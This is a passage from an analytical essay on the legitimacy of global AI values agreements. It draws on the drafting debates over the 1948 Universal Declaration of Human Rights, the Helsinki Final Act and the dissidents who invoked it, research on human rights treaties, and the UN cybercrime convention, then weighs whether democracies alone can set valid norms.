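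| Soviet: specify direct elections and equal access to public office | 9 | 36 | 11 |
| Soviet: require national laws to guarantee the rights | 10 | 32 | 14 |
| British: replace the separate article on colonies | 29 | 17 | 10 |

The proposal on free speech is a clear example of an attempt to hollow out an article. Roosevelt objected that a state could abuse the terms "democracy" and "fascism" to deny all freedom of expression without violating the article. The vote did not divide democracies from autocracies, since the majority that defeated the proposal included the dictatorships of Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic.

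The draft had a separate article extending the Declaration to people in colonies and other dependent territories. Britain wanted to replace it with a sentence in Article 2 forbidding any distinction based on the status of a person's country. Yugoslavia's delegate complained that this replaced a specific promise to colonial peoples with a general one. Britain won, but the new sentence still covered people in colonies. The Soviet proposal on self-determination failed, with India among those voting against. In 1966, after many colonies had become independent, self-determination became the first article of both of the UN's human rights covenants, the treaties that turned the Declaration's principles into law.

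After rejecting the Soviet wording on elections, the Assembly unanimously approved the original text, which makes the will of the people the basis of government authority and calls for "periodic and genuine elections". No summit text on AI is as explicit about democracy as a political system. The vote shows that the presence of dictatorships does not by itself keep such language out of a global agreement. They may have found it easy to accept, though, since the Soviet Union considered its own elections genuine even with one candidate for each seat.

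### Marriage and changing one's religion

Jamil Baroody, who represented Saudi Arabia, raised the most direct cultural objections. Gunn (2020) describes him as challenging the draft's Western bias. The article on marriage gave adults the right to marry without any limitation due to religion, and gave husbands and wives equal rights during marriage and at its end. Baroody wanted the article to grant the rights defined in each country's marriage laws instead, which would have let every government comply without changing those laws.

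Pakistan's delegate, Shaista Ikramullah, disagreed with him. The Friday Times' *Pakistan's Contribution to the Drafting of the UDHR* reports that she saw the article as protecting women after divorce and safeguarding their property, and said Pakistan could accept it. Egypt's delegate recorded a reservation, explaining that nearly all Muslim countries restricted the marriage of Muslim women to men of other faiths, but still voted for the Declaration.

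Baroody also wanted to delete the freedom to change one's religion. Several Muslim delegates feared that it would encourage Christian missionaries, whose work they associated with colonial rule. The Third Committee kept the words by 27 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. Pakistan had opposed them too, but its foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, defended the whole article on the last day. In the United Nations' *Hundred and eighty-second plenary meeting* (1948), he quotes the Koran as telling people to choose for themselves whether to believe, and says that it condemns hypocrisy rather than lack of faith. He also argues that because Islam is a missionary religion that asks people to change their faith, it must allow other religions to do the same.

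Khan (2023), in *A Courageous Muslim Voice*, credits Zafrulla Khan with saving the article. That probably overstates his role, since the committee had already voted by a wide margin to keep the words. But his speech made it much harder to argue that they were contrary to Islam itself.

It is less clear whom either man spoke for. Baroody was a Lebanese Christian in the service of the Saudi king. Zafrullah Khan was an Ahmadi, part of a religious minority that Pakistan's constitution declared non-Muslim in 1974. This suggests his views were a poor guide to what later Pakistani governments would want, though it does not affect his argument.

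### Leaving out God and nature

The first article of the draft said that human beings "are endowed by nature with reason and conscience". Brazil proposed adding that they are created in the image of God, and other Latin American countries agreed. The Netherlands wanted the preamble to mention humanity's divine origin. Chang objected that China's large population had traditions unlike those of the Christian West, and that he had refrained from asking for any mention of Chinese ideals. He hoped others would show the same restraint. Belgium proposed removing "by nature", which could suggest either biology or God, and the committee agreed. Brazil withdrew its amendment.

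Chang's argument gained little for Confucianism, although he enjoyed discussing the philosophy. According to a recollection quoted by the UN, he once advised UN officials to spend a few months studying its fundamentals. His argument worked because any delegate could apply it to their own beliefs. Lakshmi Menon of India argued similarly for leaving out political doctrines, saying it would be illogical to proclaim religious tolerance while insisting on convictions that not everyone could share.

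The text is still not neutral about where rights come from. Its preamble refers to "inherent dignity" and "inalienable rights", which implies that people do not receive their rights from the state, though the text does not say why people have them.

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, made the best-known comment on this silence. NYU GIAS's *The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* recounts that he brought philosophers together under UNESCO in 1946 to study the theory behind a universal charter of rights. Maritain reported that when someone was surprised that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, those people answered that they agreed on condition that no one asked them why.

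Philosophers call it an overlapping consensus when each side sincerely endorses the rights for its own moral reasons. But people who disagree about why a right matters will often disagree about its limits. Someone who values free speech as a means of resisting fascism may see no reason to extend it to fascists. This was roughly the Soviet position, so the question of why the right mattered, which Maritain's colleagues had avoided, came up again in the debate on the free speech article.

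### Eight abstentions

The final vote was 48 for and none against, with eight abstentions. The United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) also lists Honduras and Yemen as not voting.

The six communist states, which had lost most of their amendments, abstained for overlapping reasons. The Soviet Union said the text disregarded national sovereignty, guaranteed nothing and ignored the danger of fascism. Byelorussia wanted states to be able to limit free movement and the exchange of information. Poland objected that the text did not protect national languages and cultures, which the Nazis had tried to destroy there. Yugoslavia found the text too individualistic. Stalin had broken with Yugoslavia's leaders that summer, so it probably wasn't abstaining just to obey Moscow. Historians usually attribute Saudi Arabia's abstention to the clauses on marriage and religion.

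South Africa's delegate argued that the UN Charter was never meant to count social and economic rights as fundamental, and that his government could not promise everyone a job. He also feared that the Assembly would use the Declaration to condemn matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. He insisted that South African law gave everyone fundamental rights without distinction of race, but the United Nations' *Draft International Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) shows that in October his delegation had tried to remove equality in "dignity and rights" from Article 1. White voters had brought his government to power that May on a promise of apartheid, in an election from which the law excluded most of the population. EBSCO attributes South Africa's abstention simply to the provisions on racial discrimination.

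Canada abstained in the committee's final vote, saying that some articles concerned powers of its provinces, but it voted for the Declaration in the General Assembly.

Governments could withhold their support by abstaining, without stopping the others from adopting the Declaration. If the Assembly had required unanimity, Saudi Arabia could have insisted on removing the right to change one's religion, South Africa on weakening Article 1, and the Soviet Union on excluding fascist speech from protection. The Assembly would then have had to accept all these demands, and lose much of the text's substance, or abandon the Declaration. Another year of drafting, which the Soviet Union proposed, might also have prevented its adoption, because the Cold War was quickly getting worse.

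The later Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives some idea of the difference. Because it would be a treaty, its drafters had more reason to seek wording everyone could accept. They took eighteen years, and replaced the freedom to "change" one's religion with the freedom "to have or to adopt" one. The Assembly approved the covenant unanimously, but Saudi Arabia has never signed it.

### Whether the text is Western

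Morsink (2000), in *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, argues that the text came from a truly international negotiation and traces much of it to shared horror at Nazi crimes. On this reading, delegates did not need a common philosophy because they had recently seen what happens to people without rights. Mary Ann Glendon, in *A World Made New*, emphasises how Chang, Malik, Cassin and Roosevelt combined several traditions, and finds the result more concerned with family and community than American ideas of rights are. Susan Waltz draws attention to how often delegates from small states, including Muslim ones, changed the wording.

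Sceptics such as the legal scholar Makau Mutua reply that many of the non-Western drafters had a Western education. Chang had a doctorate from Columbia and Malik one from Harvard. Their education bears on how typical they were of their compatriots, but what they argued matters too. Zafrullah Khan trained as a barrister in London and still argued from the Koran. Chang told the Assembly that Chinese thought had influenced European ideas about rights in the eighteenth century, which, if true, makes it hard to say which ideas are Western.

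In 1947 the American Anthropological Association had sent the commission a more basic objection, written mainly by Melville Herskovits. It can be put like this:

1. People acquire their values from the culture they grow up in.
2. No scientific method can show that one culture's values are better than another's.
3. So a declaration that expresses one culture's values cannot apply to all human beings.

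The conclusion assumes that the values in the Declaration belong to one culture, but the debate between Ikramullah and Baroody suggests that people within a culture can disagree about them. The statement also demanded respect for cultural differences, which is itself a value that some cultures reject. The statement seems to acknowledge the problem. It adds that where a political system denies citizens a part in government, the people's underlying values might help them see what their rulers are doing. Like the legitimacy argument, this assumes that a government may not represent its people's culture. In 1999 the association adopted a new declaration in support of human rights.

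### Peoples without a seat

The sceptics have a stronger case about who was absent. Only four African countries were members of the UN in 1948: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. Byelorussia's delegate exaggerated in saying that colonial peoples made up almost half of humanity. The UN's usual figure for 1945 is about 750 million, or nearly a third, and the independence of India, Pakistan and Burma had since cut that by more than half. Hundreds of millions of people in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean still had no delegate they had chosen.

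Most colonised people lived under Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which were all democracies at home. Portugal and Spain, the colonial powers under dictatorships, were not yet UN members. Excluding every undemocratic government would therefore have done nothing for colonised peoples, and would have removed some of the delegations that raised their situation most often. The Soviet bloc raised it partly for propaganda, and Stalin had deported whole nationalities. But someone in Kenya still had more to gain from hypocritical delegates who mentioned the colonies than from sincere democrats who preferred not to.

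India, which was becoming a democracy, also spoke up for them. Menon said that a newly independent country had a duty to help those that were not yet independent. She was their advocate rather than their representative, since no Kenyan had authorised her either.

### Mandates, arguments and later endorsement

The mandates of the governments that voted for the Declaration in 1948 cannot explain why it has authority. Many were dictatorships or monarchies, and in Peru and Venezuela the army had seized power within the previous seven weeks. The elected governments had mandates only from their own voters, and some of these governments ruled millions of people who had no vote.

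Argument explains more, particularly about the Declaration's content. Chang's case for leaving out God and Zafrullah Khan's case for religious freedom were good regardless of who made them, and they fit Sen's view of what makes a value universal. But good arguments sometimes lost. The delegates who wanted to protect national minorities had a strong case, yet the Declaration has no article on the subject.

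Later endorsement did most to make up for the absences. Gunn notes that many newly independent states wrote the Declaration into their laws and constitutions. In a 1960 resolution, the Assembly called for an end to colonialism and told all states to observe the Declaration faithfully. Former colonies voted for the resolution, while Britain, France, Belgium and the United States abstained. In 1966, a much larger UN approved the two covenants unanimously. openDemocracy's *How human rights went global* takes this vote as a sign that the abstentions of 1948 were not definitive.

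However, most of this endorsement again came from governments, many of them authoritarian. Their votes widened participation but did not show that their peoples agreed. The endorsement also did not settle every dispute. In a United Nations debate in the 1970s, delegates still had doubts about the right to change one's religion, and the Dutch delegate was surprised to find Saudi Arabia and the socialist states in complete agreement.

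Better evidence comes from people who used the Declaration against their own rulers. South African History Online reproduces a text by opponents of apartheid that compares the country's laws with the Declaration. It quotes the article on education to condemn the Bantu Education Act, which gave Black children a separate and inferior schooling, and the article on free expression to condemn censorship. The South African government had not voted for either article, and the protesters had no part in drafting them. They could have rejected the Declaration as the work of foreigners and colonial powers, but they chose to rely on it at some risk to themselves. They may have done so partly because it was useful abroad, and they did not speak for every South African. But nobody had pressed them to agree, which cannot be said of many of the governments that signed up.

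## The Helsinki Final Act and the effects of inclusion

On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which the Soviet Union and its allies promised to respect human rights. Few people at the time expected them to keep that promise, but opponents of communist rule in Eastern Europe could later accuse their governments of breaking it. Opponents of South Africa's government could not make the same accusation when they quoted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because the government had abstained in the vote on it.

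The Final Act is the best-known agreement that may have worked through socialization, the process by which states that endorsed a norm for show face pressure to follow it and may eventually accept it. Critics of inclusion expect repressive states to strip the norm of its substance instead. Their best recent example is the UN's convention on cybercrime, which began as a Russian proposal.

### The bargain of 1975

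The United States, Canada and nearly every European state signed the Final Act. At least nine of the signatories had authoritarian governments: eight communist states and Francisco Franco's Spain.

Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept the borders that the Second World War had left in Europe. Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords* describes them as pleased to have finally won official acceptance. They got slightly less than they wanted, because the Final Act rules out changing frontiers by force but allows states to change them by peaceful agreement. They also got Principle VI, on non-intervention in internal affairs. According to a summary by CVCE, an online archive of European history, the principle covers economic and political coercion as well as armed force.

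Western governments got Principle VII, in which every signatory promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief and to act in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The principle also confirms that individuals have a right "to know and act upon" their rights. A separate part of the text includes provisions on family visits, marriages between citizens of different states and working conditions for foreign journalists.

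Like an AI summit declaration, the Final Act was not a treaty, and no court could enforce it. But it required each government to publish the text at home and make it known as widely as possible, and it committed the signatories to meet again to discuss how they had carried it out.

The Final Act did not settle what would happen when Principle VI, on non-intervention, conflicted with Principle VII, on human rights. A Canadian diplomat who asked about a prisoner in Kyiv could be upholding human rights or interfering in Soviet affairs. Most observers in 1975 assumed that non-intervention would take precedence.

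### How citizens used the promise

In *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) argues that the Final Act's human rights norms contributed directly to the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe. The process began when Soviet newspapers printed the whole text. Someone who wanted to join relatives abroad could then cite a promise printed in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's own paper, instead of one heard on a foreign broadcast.

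Citizens then began to check whether their governments were keeping the promises made at Helsinki. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected evidence about political prisoners, persecuted believers and people the authorities would not let emigrate, and sent reports to the governments that had signed the Act. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, after the authorities put members of a rock band on trial, more than 240 people signed Charter 77, a statement published in January 1977. They said they were not a political opposition and asked the government to respect rights it had already accepted, including at Helsinki.

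Sympathisers abroad gave these groups an audience. Millicent Fenwick, an American congresswoman who had met dissidents in Moscow, proposed a commission to monitor the Final Act, and Congress set it up in 1976. In New York, private citizens founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch. Western radio stations broadcast the monitors' findings back into the Soviet Union.

The review meetings gave Western governments regular occasions to use this evidence. At Belgrade in 1977 and 1978, the American delegation raised individual cases. Soviet delegates called this interference, and the closing document did not mention human rights. At Madrid, between 1980 and 1983, more Western governments raised cases. Soviet delegates often replied by criticising unemployment and racism in the United States, which made it harder for them to maintain that one government may not question how another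 treats its citizens.

The third meeting, in Vienna, began in 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. His government offered to host a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments used their consent as leverage, and by the time they agreed in January 1989, the Soviet Union had freed hundreds of political prisoners and stopped jamming foreign radio stations.

Political scientists have since developed a general five-stage model of this process, which Neumayer describes in *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?* (2005). A government represses its people, denies that outsiders may judge it, makes tactical concessions, accepts the norm in principle and finally follows it. Rulers tend to underestimate the effect of the concessions, which are meant to quieten critics but can give them the confidence and the arguments to ask for more.

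### Arrests and rival explanations

For about ten years the Final Act mostly brought trouble to the people who relied on it. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Mykola Matusevych, a founder of the Ukrainian group, received the same sentence, and by 1981 the authorities had jailed all of that group's members. In September 1982 the three members of the Moscow group who were still free announced that it was closing. The poet Vasyl Stus, who had joined the Ukrainian group, died in a camp in September 1985, six months after Gorbachev took office.

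Neumayer notes that under the five-stage model, a country can move through the stages very quickly or very slowly, and may never complete them. This makes the model hard to refute, because a defender can say that the Soviet Union was still at the stage of denial. Someone watching in 1982 could not have known whether the Final Act was working slowly or had failed.

Economic decline is an obvious alternative explanation for the fall of communist governments in 1989. The price of oil, the Soviet Union's main export, collapsed in 1986, and several of its allies owed Western banks more than they could easily repay. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that communist establishments largely brought themselves down, and that Poland was the only country with a large organised opposition. Gorbachev's choices also mattered. He allowed contested elections and did not send troops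 when his allies lost control, whereas another Soviet leader might have refused the elections and sent the troops.

These explanations are compatible with Thomas's, since he claims only that Helsinki contributed to the outcome. They also leave him something to explain, because a failing economy does not by itself lead a government to release dissidents and hold elections. China's leaders responded to economic failure by freeing markets while keeping one-party rule.

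Albania and Romania offer a rough test of whether signing the Act led to change. Albania was the only communist state in Europe that refused to sign, and its communists still lost power, though later than the others. Romania signed, but its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, remained highly repressive until a violent uprising overthrew him in December 1989. A government's signature was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for change. The Act could still have helped, even in Albania, where people had just watched neighbouring regimes that signed it fall.

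Historians who credit the Final Act with influence disagree about how it worked. In *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), Sarah Snyder emphasises the network that connected dissidents with private groups and diplomats in the West. Michael Cotey Morgan, in *The Final Act* (2018), gives more attention to the negotiations. He traces the agreement to crises in both blocs during the 1960s and thinks it provided a blueprint for ending the Cold War. Christian Peterson's *Globalizing Human Rights* (2012) stresses that private citizens enlisted the US government, and that Presidents Carter and Reagan both made supporting them part of their policy towards Moscow. If Peterson is right, the monitors needed a powerful government that would keep raising their cases. The United States would be unlikely to play that role in AI talks now, given how far it has withdrawn from the human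 rights language it once promoted at the UN.

### Statistical studies of human rights treaties

Scholars study Helsinki partly because dramatic events followed it, so it may not be typical. Several have therefore compared many countries to see whether governments treat people better after ratifying human rights treaties.

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better human rights records, but they might have had them anyway, so she controlled for each country's wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and record in the previous year.

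For most of the global treaties, Hathaway then found no statistically significant difference. The exceptions were the conventions on genocide and torture, where countries that ratified had worse records than expected. Both results depended on whether she controlled for lasting differences between countries. The genocide result disappeared without that control, while the torture result appeared only without it. She also warns that abusive governments may be more inclined to ratify, and that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. Her explanation is that ratifying lets a government express support for a norm without giving up much, which can relieve the pressure to do anything else. She did find signs that ratification is associated with better practices in full democracies.

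In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied killings, torture, disappearances and arbitrary detention from 1976 to 1999. They describe a "paradox of empty promises" in which governments often ratify treaties as window dressing and sometimes become more repressive afterwards, but campaigners use the same treaties to press for improvements, with some success. Guatemala had ratified all six main treaties by 1992, and violations there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui note that Thomas had made a similar argument about the Final Act from historical evidence.

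Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, found that states with very bad human rights records ratify human rights treaties at similar rates to states with good ones. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010) report that autocrats who join these treaties stay in office longer than those who do not. This does not prove that joining keeps them in office, since secure rulers may feel freer to sign, but if signing usually weakened autocrats, one would expect those who signed to lose office sooner.

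Neumayer found that ratification rarely improves matters in every country. Improvement is more likely in countries that are more democratic or whose citizens take part more in international non-governmental organisations. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, ratification has no effect and is sometimes associated with more violations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, likewise conclude that treaties may be failing in the countries that most need reform.

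Beth Simmons is more optimistic. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, she combines statistics with case studies and finds that ratifying a human rights treaty improves a country's practices on average. She attributes this to people inside the country, who can use the treaty to set the political agenda, bring lawsuits and organise. The effects are largest in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people have a reason to demand rights and some chance of getting them. Ratification does more to reduce torture where courts are at least moderately independent.

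Simmons and the more pessimistic scholars disagree about the average effect of treaties, but they largely agree that a treaty needs someone in the country who can use it. On this evidence, including Kenya or Serbia in an AI values agreement is more likely to change conduct than including China or North Korea. The countries where inclusion is most promising are also the hardest to classify in indices of democracy.

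The Soviet Union in 1975 was extremely autocratic and had hardly any independent organisations, so these studies would have predicted the arrests but not the concessions that followed. But the studies mostly examine treaties with weak monitoring, so they provide little evidence about a process that combined publicity, repeated meetings and things the government wanted.

### Authoritarian international law

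The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg is more concerned that governments will change international law than that they will break it. In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), he divides international law into three kinds. Some protects democracy, such as agreements on free elections. Most is neutral, such as rules for sharing a river. The third kind, authoritarian international law, consists of rules, practices and rhetoric designed to help authoritarian rule last longer or reach further.

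Ginsburg begins by assuming that all leaders want to stay in office. A democratic leader has to satisfy a large part of the electorate, while an autocrat can rely on a smaller group and on control of information. Autocrats therefore benefit from agreements that help them find opponents who have fled abroad, and have little use for courts that might rule against them.

His main example is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose early members included China, Russia and several Central Asian states. Its treaties commit members to act together against terrorism, separatism and extremism. International law already had many rules on terrorism, but separatism and extremism were new and vaguer offences. Extradition treaties often let a state refuse to hand over people accused of political crimes, unless a multilateral treaty requires it to prosecute or extradite them. Governments can get around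 this protection by putting extremism in a multilateral treaty. After riots in the Chinese city of Urumqi in 2009, Kyrgyzstan detained people who had organised a protest against China, and Kazakhstan and Russia sent suspects and dissidents back.

He finds milder changes at the UN. Authoritarian states were about 30 per cent of the main sponsors of human rights resolutions in 2009 and about 45 per cent in 2018 and 2019. China has used such resolutions to promote "win-win cooperation", a phrase that does not obviously cover a citizen's complaint against a government.

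Ginsburg does not claim that these developments amount to a revolution, and he allows that the new norms may stay within particular regions. He also found that democracies conclude more treaties and bring more international cases than autocracies do. Democracies also have vague terrorism laws, so a vague definition does not by itself make an offence authoritarian. The Shanghai treaties seem distinctive because, under them, governments that citizens cannot remove help each other suppress people who want to remove them.

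### The UN cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime can be used to test this theory because nearly every government helped to negotiate it. Russia never signed the existing treaty on the subject, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. It presented its own draft in 2016 at a forum organised by its security service. Seventy-nine states, fewer than half of the UN's members, voted in December 2019 to start negotiating a global convention.

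Russia wanted the UN cybercrime convention to cover much more than hacking. According to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*, Russia, China, Iran and even India asked for many extra offences, including speech that promotes extremism or threatens national security. A coalition of democracies kept these out and based the text largely on the Budapest Convention. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* reports that Iran, Russia, Syria and about two dozen other states also tried and failed to delete a clause that lets a state refuse to help with political persecution. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

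This is a point in favour of taking part, since nobody would have defended that clause if the democracies had boycotted the talks. But the clause protects less than it might seem to. The convention obliges states to help each other gather electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Suppose a country punishes insulting its president with five years in prison and asks another for a critic's emails. The other government may refuse, but the clause doesn't require it to, and a government that dislikes the same critic probably won't. Another article says that the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights, but leaves governments to apply this to themselves. Safeguards on surveillance likewise depend on each state's domestic law, and independent review is only domestic.

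*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the convention by December 2026 and three had ratified it. It needs forty ratifications to take effect. Freedom House rates all three ratifying countries, Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, as Not Free. Germany, Canada, India and Norway signed during 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States has not signed. The Russian initiative has not displaced the Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

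Governments are already discussing a protocol that would add offences to the new convention, and they will meet in Vienna in January 2027 to consider it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. The European Union, Norway, Britain and New Zealand have asked for evidence that new offences are needed. The United States considers the talks premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*.

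China's proposal should interest anyone drafting AI values. A summit declaration could say without controversy that AI should not deceive the public. But a law that made such deception a crime would let a government prosecute people for claims it considers false.

Governments also disagree, less visibly, about who may speak when the parties meet to review the convention. In January 2026 they failed to agree on rules for non-governmental organisations. Anjum and Abdalla write that the proposals under discussion include limits on referring to the situation in particular countries. A similar rule at Belgrade or Madrid would have stopped Western delegates from raising the cases of people like Orlov.

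### Conditions for socialization in AI talks

The history and the statistics suggest that signing an agreement changes a government's conduct when people in the country can read its promises, other governments regularly ask about them, someone inside the country can collect evidence, and the government wants something that depends on its answers. Current AI processes meet few of these conditions.

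| Process | Publication at home | Review of each government's conduct | Domestic monitors | Benefits linked to conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act | Required | At Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna | Unofficial groups, at great risk | Trade, recognition and later the Moscow conference |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Encouraged | Governments report on themselves | May contribute to national assessments | None |
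| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Not required | None | No role | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI | Not required | None, as it discusses AI in general | May submit statements | None |
| China's AI cooperation organisation | Not required | None announced | None announced | Training and technology, with no human rights condition announced |

AI declarations are easier to publish than the Final Act was in 1975, because anyone with an open internet connection can find them. But the Soviet authorities themselves printed the Final Act in the ruling party's newspaper, which made it awkward for them to treat possession of it as subversive. A declaration available only on a foreign website would not give its readers the same protection. A clause requiring governments to publish an AI declaration in their official languages would require little effort, and a refusal to accept it would be informative.

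**Review** is the largest gap. AI summits take place regularly, but each host has written a new text without reviewing what governments did about the last one. The most promising occasion is the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the session starting in September 2027. Observers can easily tell whether a government has kept the Compact's promise on internet shutdowns. The Council of Europe's AI treaty will require its parties to report on what they have done, though few authoritarian governments are likely to join.

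Many of the countries that have endorsed AI texts have domestic monitors, including Serbia, Kenya and India. In China and Russia, monitors face conditions much like those of the 1970s. A Moscow court dissolved the revived Moscow Helsinki Group in January 2023. Orlov's group had no permission either, so people might take similar risks again, but it would be wrong to design an agreement that depends on this. Outsiders can do some monitoring too. Foreign researchers have learned a good deal about surveillance in Xinjiang from leaked police files and Chinese authorities' procurement notices. These sources are less useful for finding out how an algorithm treats a particular person, and authorities can stop publishing the notices if they realize researchers are using them.

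Most governments want chips, computing power, training and access to advanced models, but nobody has tied these benefits to human rights promises the way Western governments tied the Moscow conference to the release of prisoners. The United States has restricted chip sales to China mainly for security reasons, and Chinese offers of help to developing countries do not depend on how those countries treat their critics. Competition between the two makes conditions harder to impose than in the 1980s, because a government that dislikes one supplier's terms for AI can now often turn to the other. The Soviet government had no alternative source for the credit and recognition it wanted from the West.

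## Norms set by democracies alone

If signing an agreement on AI rarely changes how the most repressive governments behave, democracies may see little reason to bargain with them over its wording. Democracies could be much more specific about elections, censorship and surveillance in an agreement of their own. But AI systems affect people in every country, and many of those people would have had no say in the agreement, even through their governments.

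### Origin, acceptance and validity

Suppose officials from three democracies, Norway, Uruguay and Japan, write a rule that no court may convict someone solely on the output of an AI system. The rule is valid if there are good reasons for it, regardless of who wrote it or how many people and governments accept it. The main reason is that AI systems make mistakes and a defendant cannot cross-examine one, which is as true in Saudi Arabia as in Norway.

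The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also separates acceptance from validity, since a community may recognise a norm that does not deserve recognition. For example, everyone in a village, including the widows, might agree that widows cannot inherit land, but their agreement would not make the rule right. Sen relied on the same distinction when he denied that universal values need universal consent. But both philosophers think we need other people's objections to find out whether a norm is valid, and a group of only democracies hears only some of those objections.

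### Why authorship might not matter

The argument that a club's norm can be valid for everyone goes roughly like this.

1. A norm is valid for everyone if the reasons for it hold for everyone, whoever wrote it.
2. Free societies test reasons better than unfree ones, because critics can speak openly.
3. So democracies can write a norm that is valid for everyone, and are more likely to do so without governments that silence critics.

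The first premise is plausible for broad principles. It would be odd to reject the rule about convictions because a Norwegian proposed it. But many rules require a choice between several reasonable answers. A country that limits how long the police may keep face-recognition footage might reasonably choose a week or a month, and people elsewhere can fairly ask what entitles Norwegian officials to choose the limit for them.

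John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of the second premise in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that we can rely on an opinion only if everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it. Free debate helps less when all the participants share a prejudice. Athens was a cultivated democracy with unusually lively public debate, yet Adam Smith observed that it let parents abandon unwanted infants and that its philosophers defended the custom.

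Democracies can also overlook facts about other places. Suppose the three governments add a rule that no AI system may diagnose a patient without a doctor's approval. In a Malawian village a day's journey from the nearest doctor, the rule could leave people with no diagnosis. The drafters could miss this even in free debate if nobody from such a village took part.

### Why people might need to contest a norm

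Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion, where anyone may question any claim and nobody is under pressure. He wants people to actually hold such discussions, whereas a philosopher can think through Rawls's original position alone. Habermas's view supports an argument against letting only democracies set the norms.

1. A norm is valid for people only if they could agree to it in a free discussion.
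2. Nobody can reliably tell what other people would say in that discussion without hearing them.
3. A club of democracies writes its norms without hearing people in other countries.
4. So the club cannot know whether its norms are valid for those people.

Habermas used similar reasoning against the American invasion of Iraq. In *Interpreting the Fall of a Monument* (2003), he argued that even a well-meaning superpower cannot be sure that it acts in other countries' interests, because it sees those interests only from its own point of view.

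One objection to the first premise is that it seems to give a veto to people who profit from injustice. A police chief who relies on forced confessions will not agree to a ban on them. Habermas can reply that a refusal counts only if the person can defend it with reasons that others could accept. But someone then has to judge which reasons are acceptable, and people outside the club may suspect that its members will dismiss any reasons they dislike.

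The second premise is too strong for the most basic norms, since nobody has to consult prisoners to learn that they would reject torture. It is more convincing for privacy or family life, where people's needs differ and are harder to guess.

The third premise is true of only some clubs, because a club can publish its drafts and take comments from anywhere. Inviting authoritarian governments would not necessarily help, since including a Saudi minister does not allow a Saudi blogger to contest anything. Habermas's argument therefore supports hearing the people a norm affects much more strongly than it supports including their governments, although a minister may still raise a good objection that everyone else has missed.

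In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen describes a way of hearing outsiders without giving them a vote. He contrasts closed impartiality, in which a group considers only its own members' views, with open impartiality, in which it also considers outsiders' views. Under closed impartiality, a group can be fair to its own members and still neglect outsiders whom its decisions affect. Its shared prejudices also go unchallenged, as in Smith's example of Athens. Sen thinks a person's view can matter because the decision affects them or because they see something the group has missed.

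He discusses a 2005 US Supreme Court decision that banned executing people for crimes they had committed as minors. The majority noted that almost no other country allowed such executions, and Justice Antonin Scalia objected to giving weight to foreign opinion. The majority treated other countries' agreement as a reason to re-examine an American practice, without letting foreigners decide American law. A club of democracies could treat criticism from Lagos or Beijing in the same way.

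### Proposals for a league of democracies

In the 2000s several American scholars proposed that democracies form their own organisation to act together. In *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (2006), John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter called for a "Concert of Democracies" as an alternative if the UN could not be reformed. Its members would promise to hold regular multiparty elections, protect civil rights through independent courts and not use force against each other. In *Democracies of the World, Unite* (2007), Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay proposed a similar body, made up of about sixty countries in which a return to autocracy was practically unthinkable.

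In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Allen Buchanan made the narrower proposal that democracies that respect human rights could agree by treaty on when to intervene against mass atrocities. He chose democracies because he thought their courts, elections and free press would make them easier to hold to account if they abused the power, not because he thought they spoke for the whole world.

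All these authors were responding partly to the UN Security Council, where one permanent member can block military action. That problem hardly arises for AI values. No government can veto a General Assembly resolution or stop sixty democracies from publishing a declaration, so the case for a league on AI has to rest on the quality of the text it would produce.

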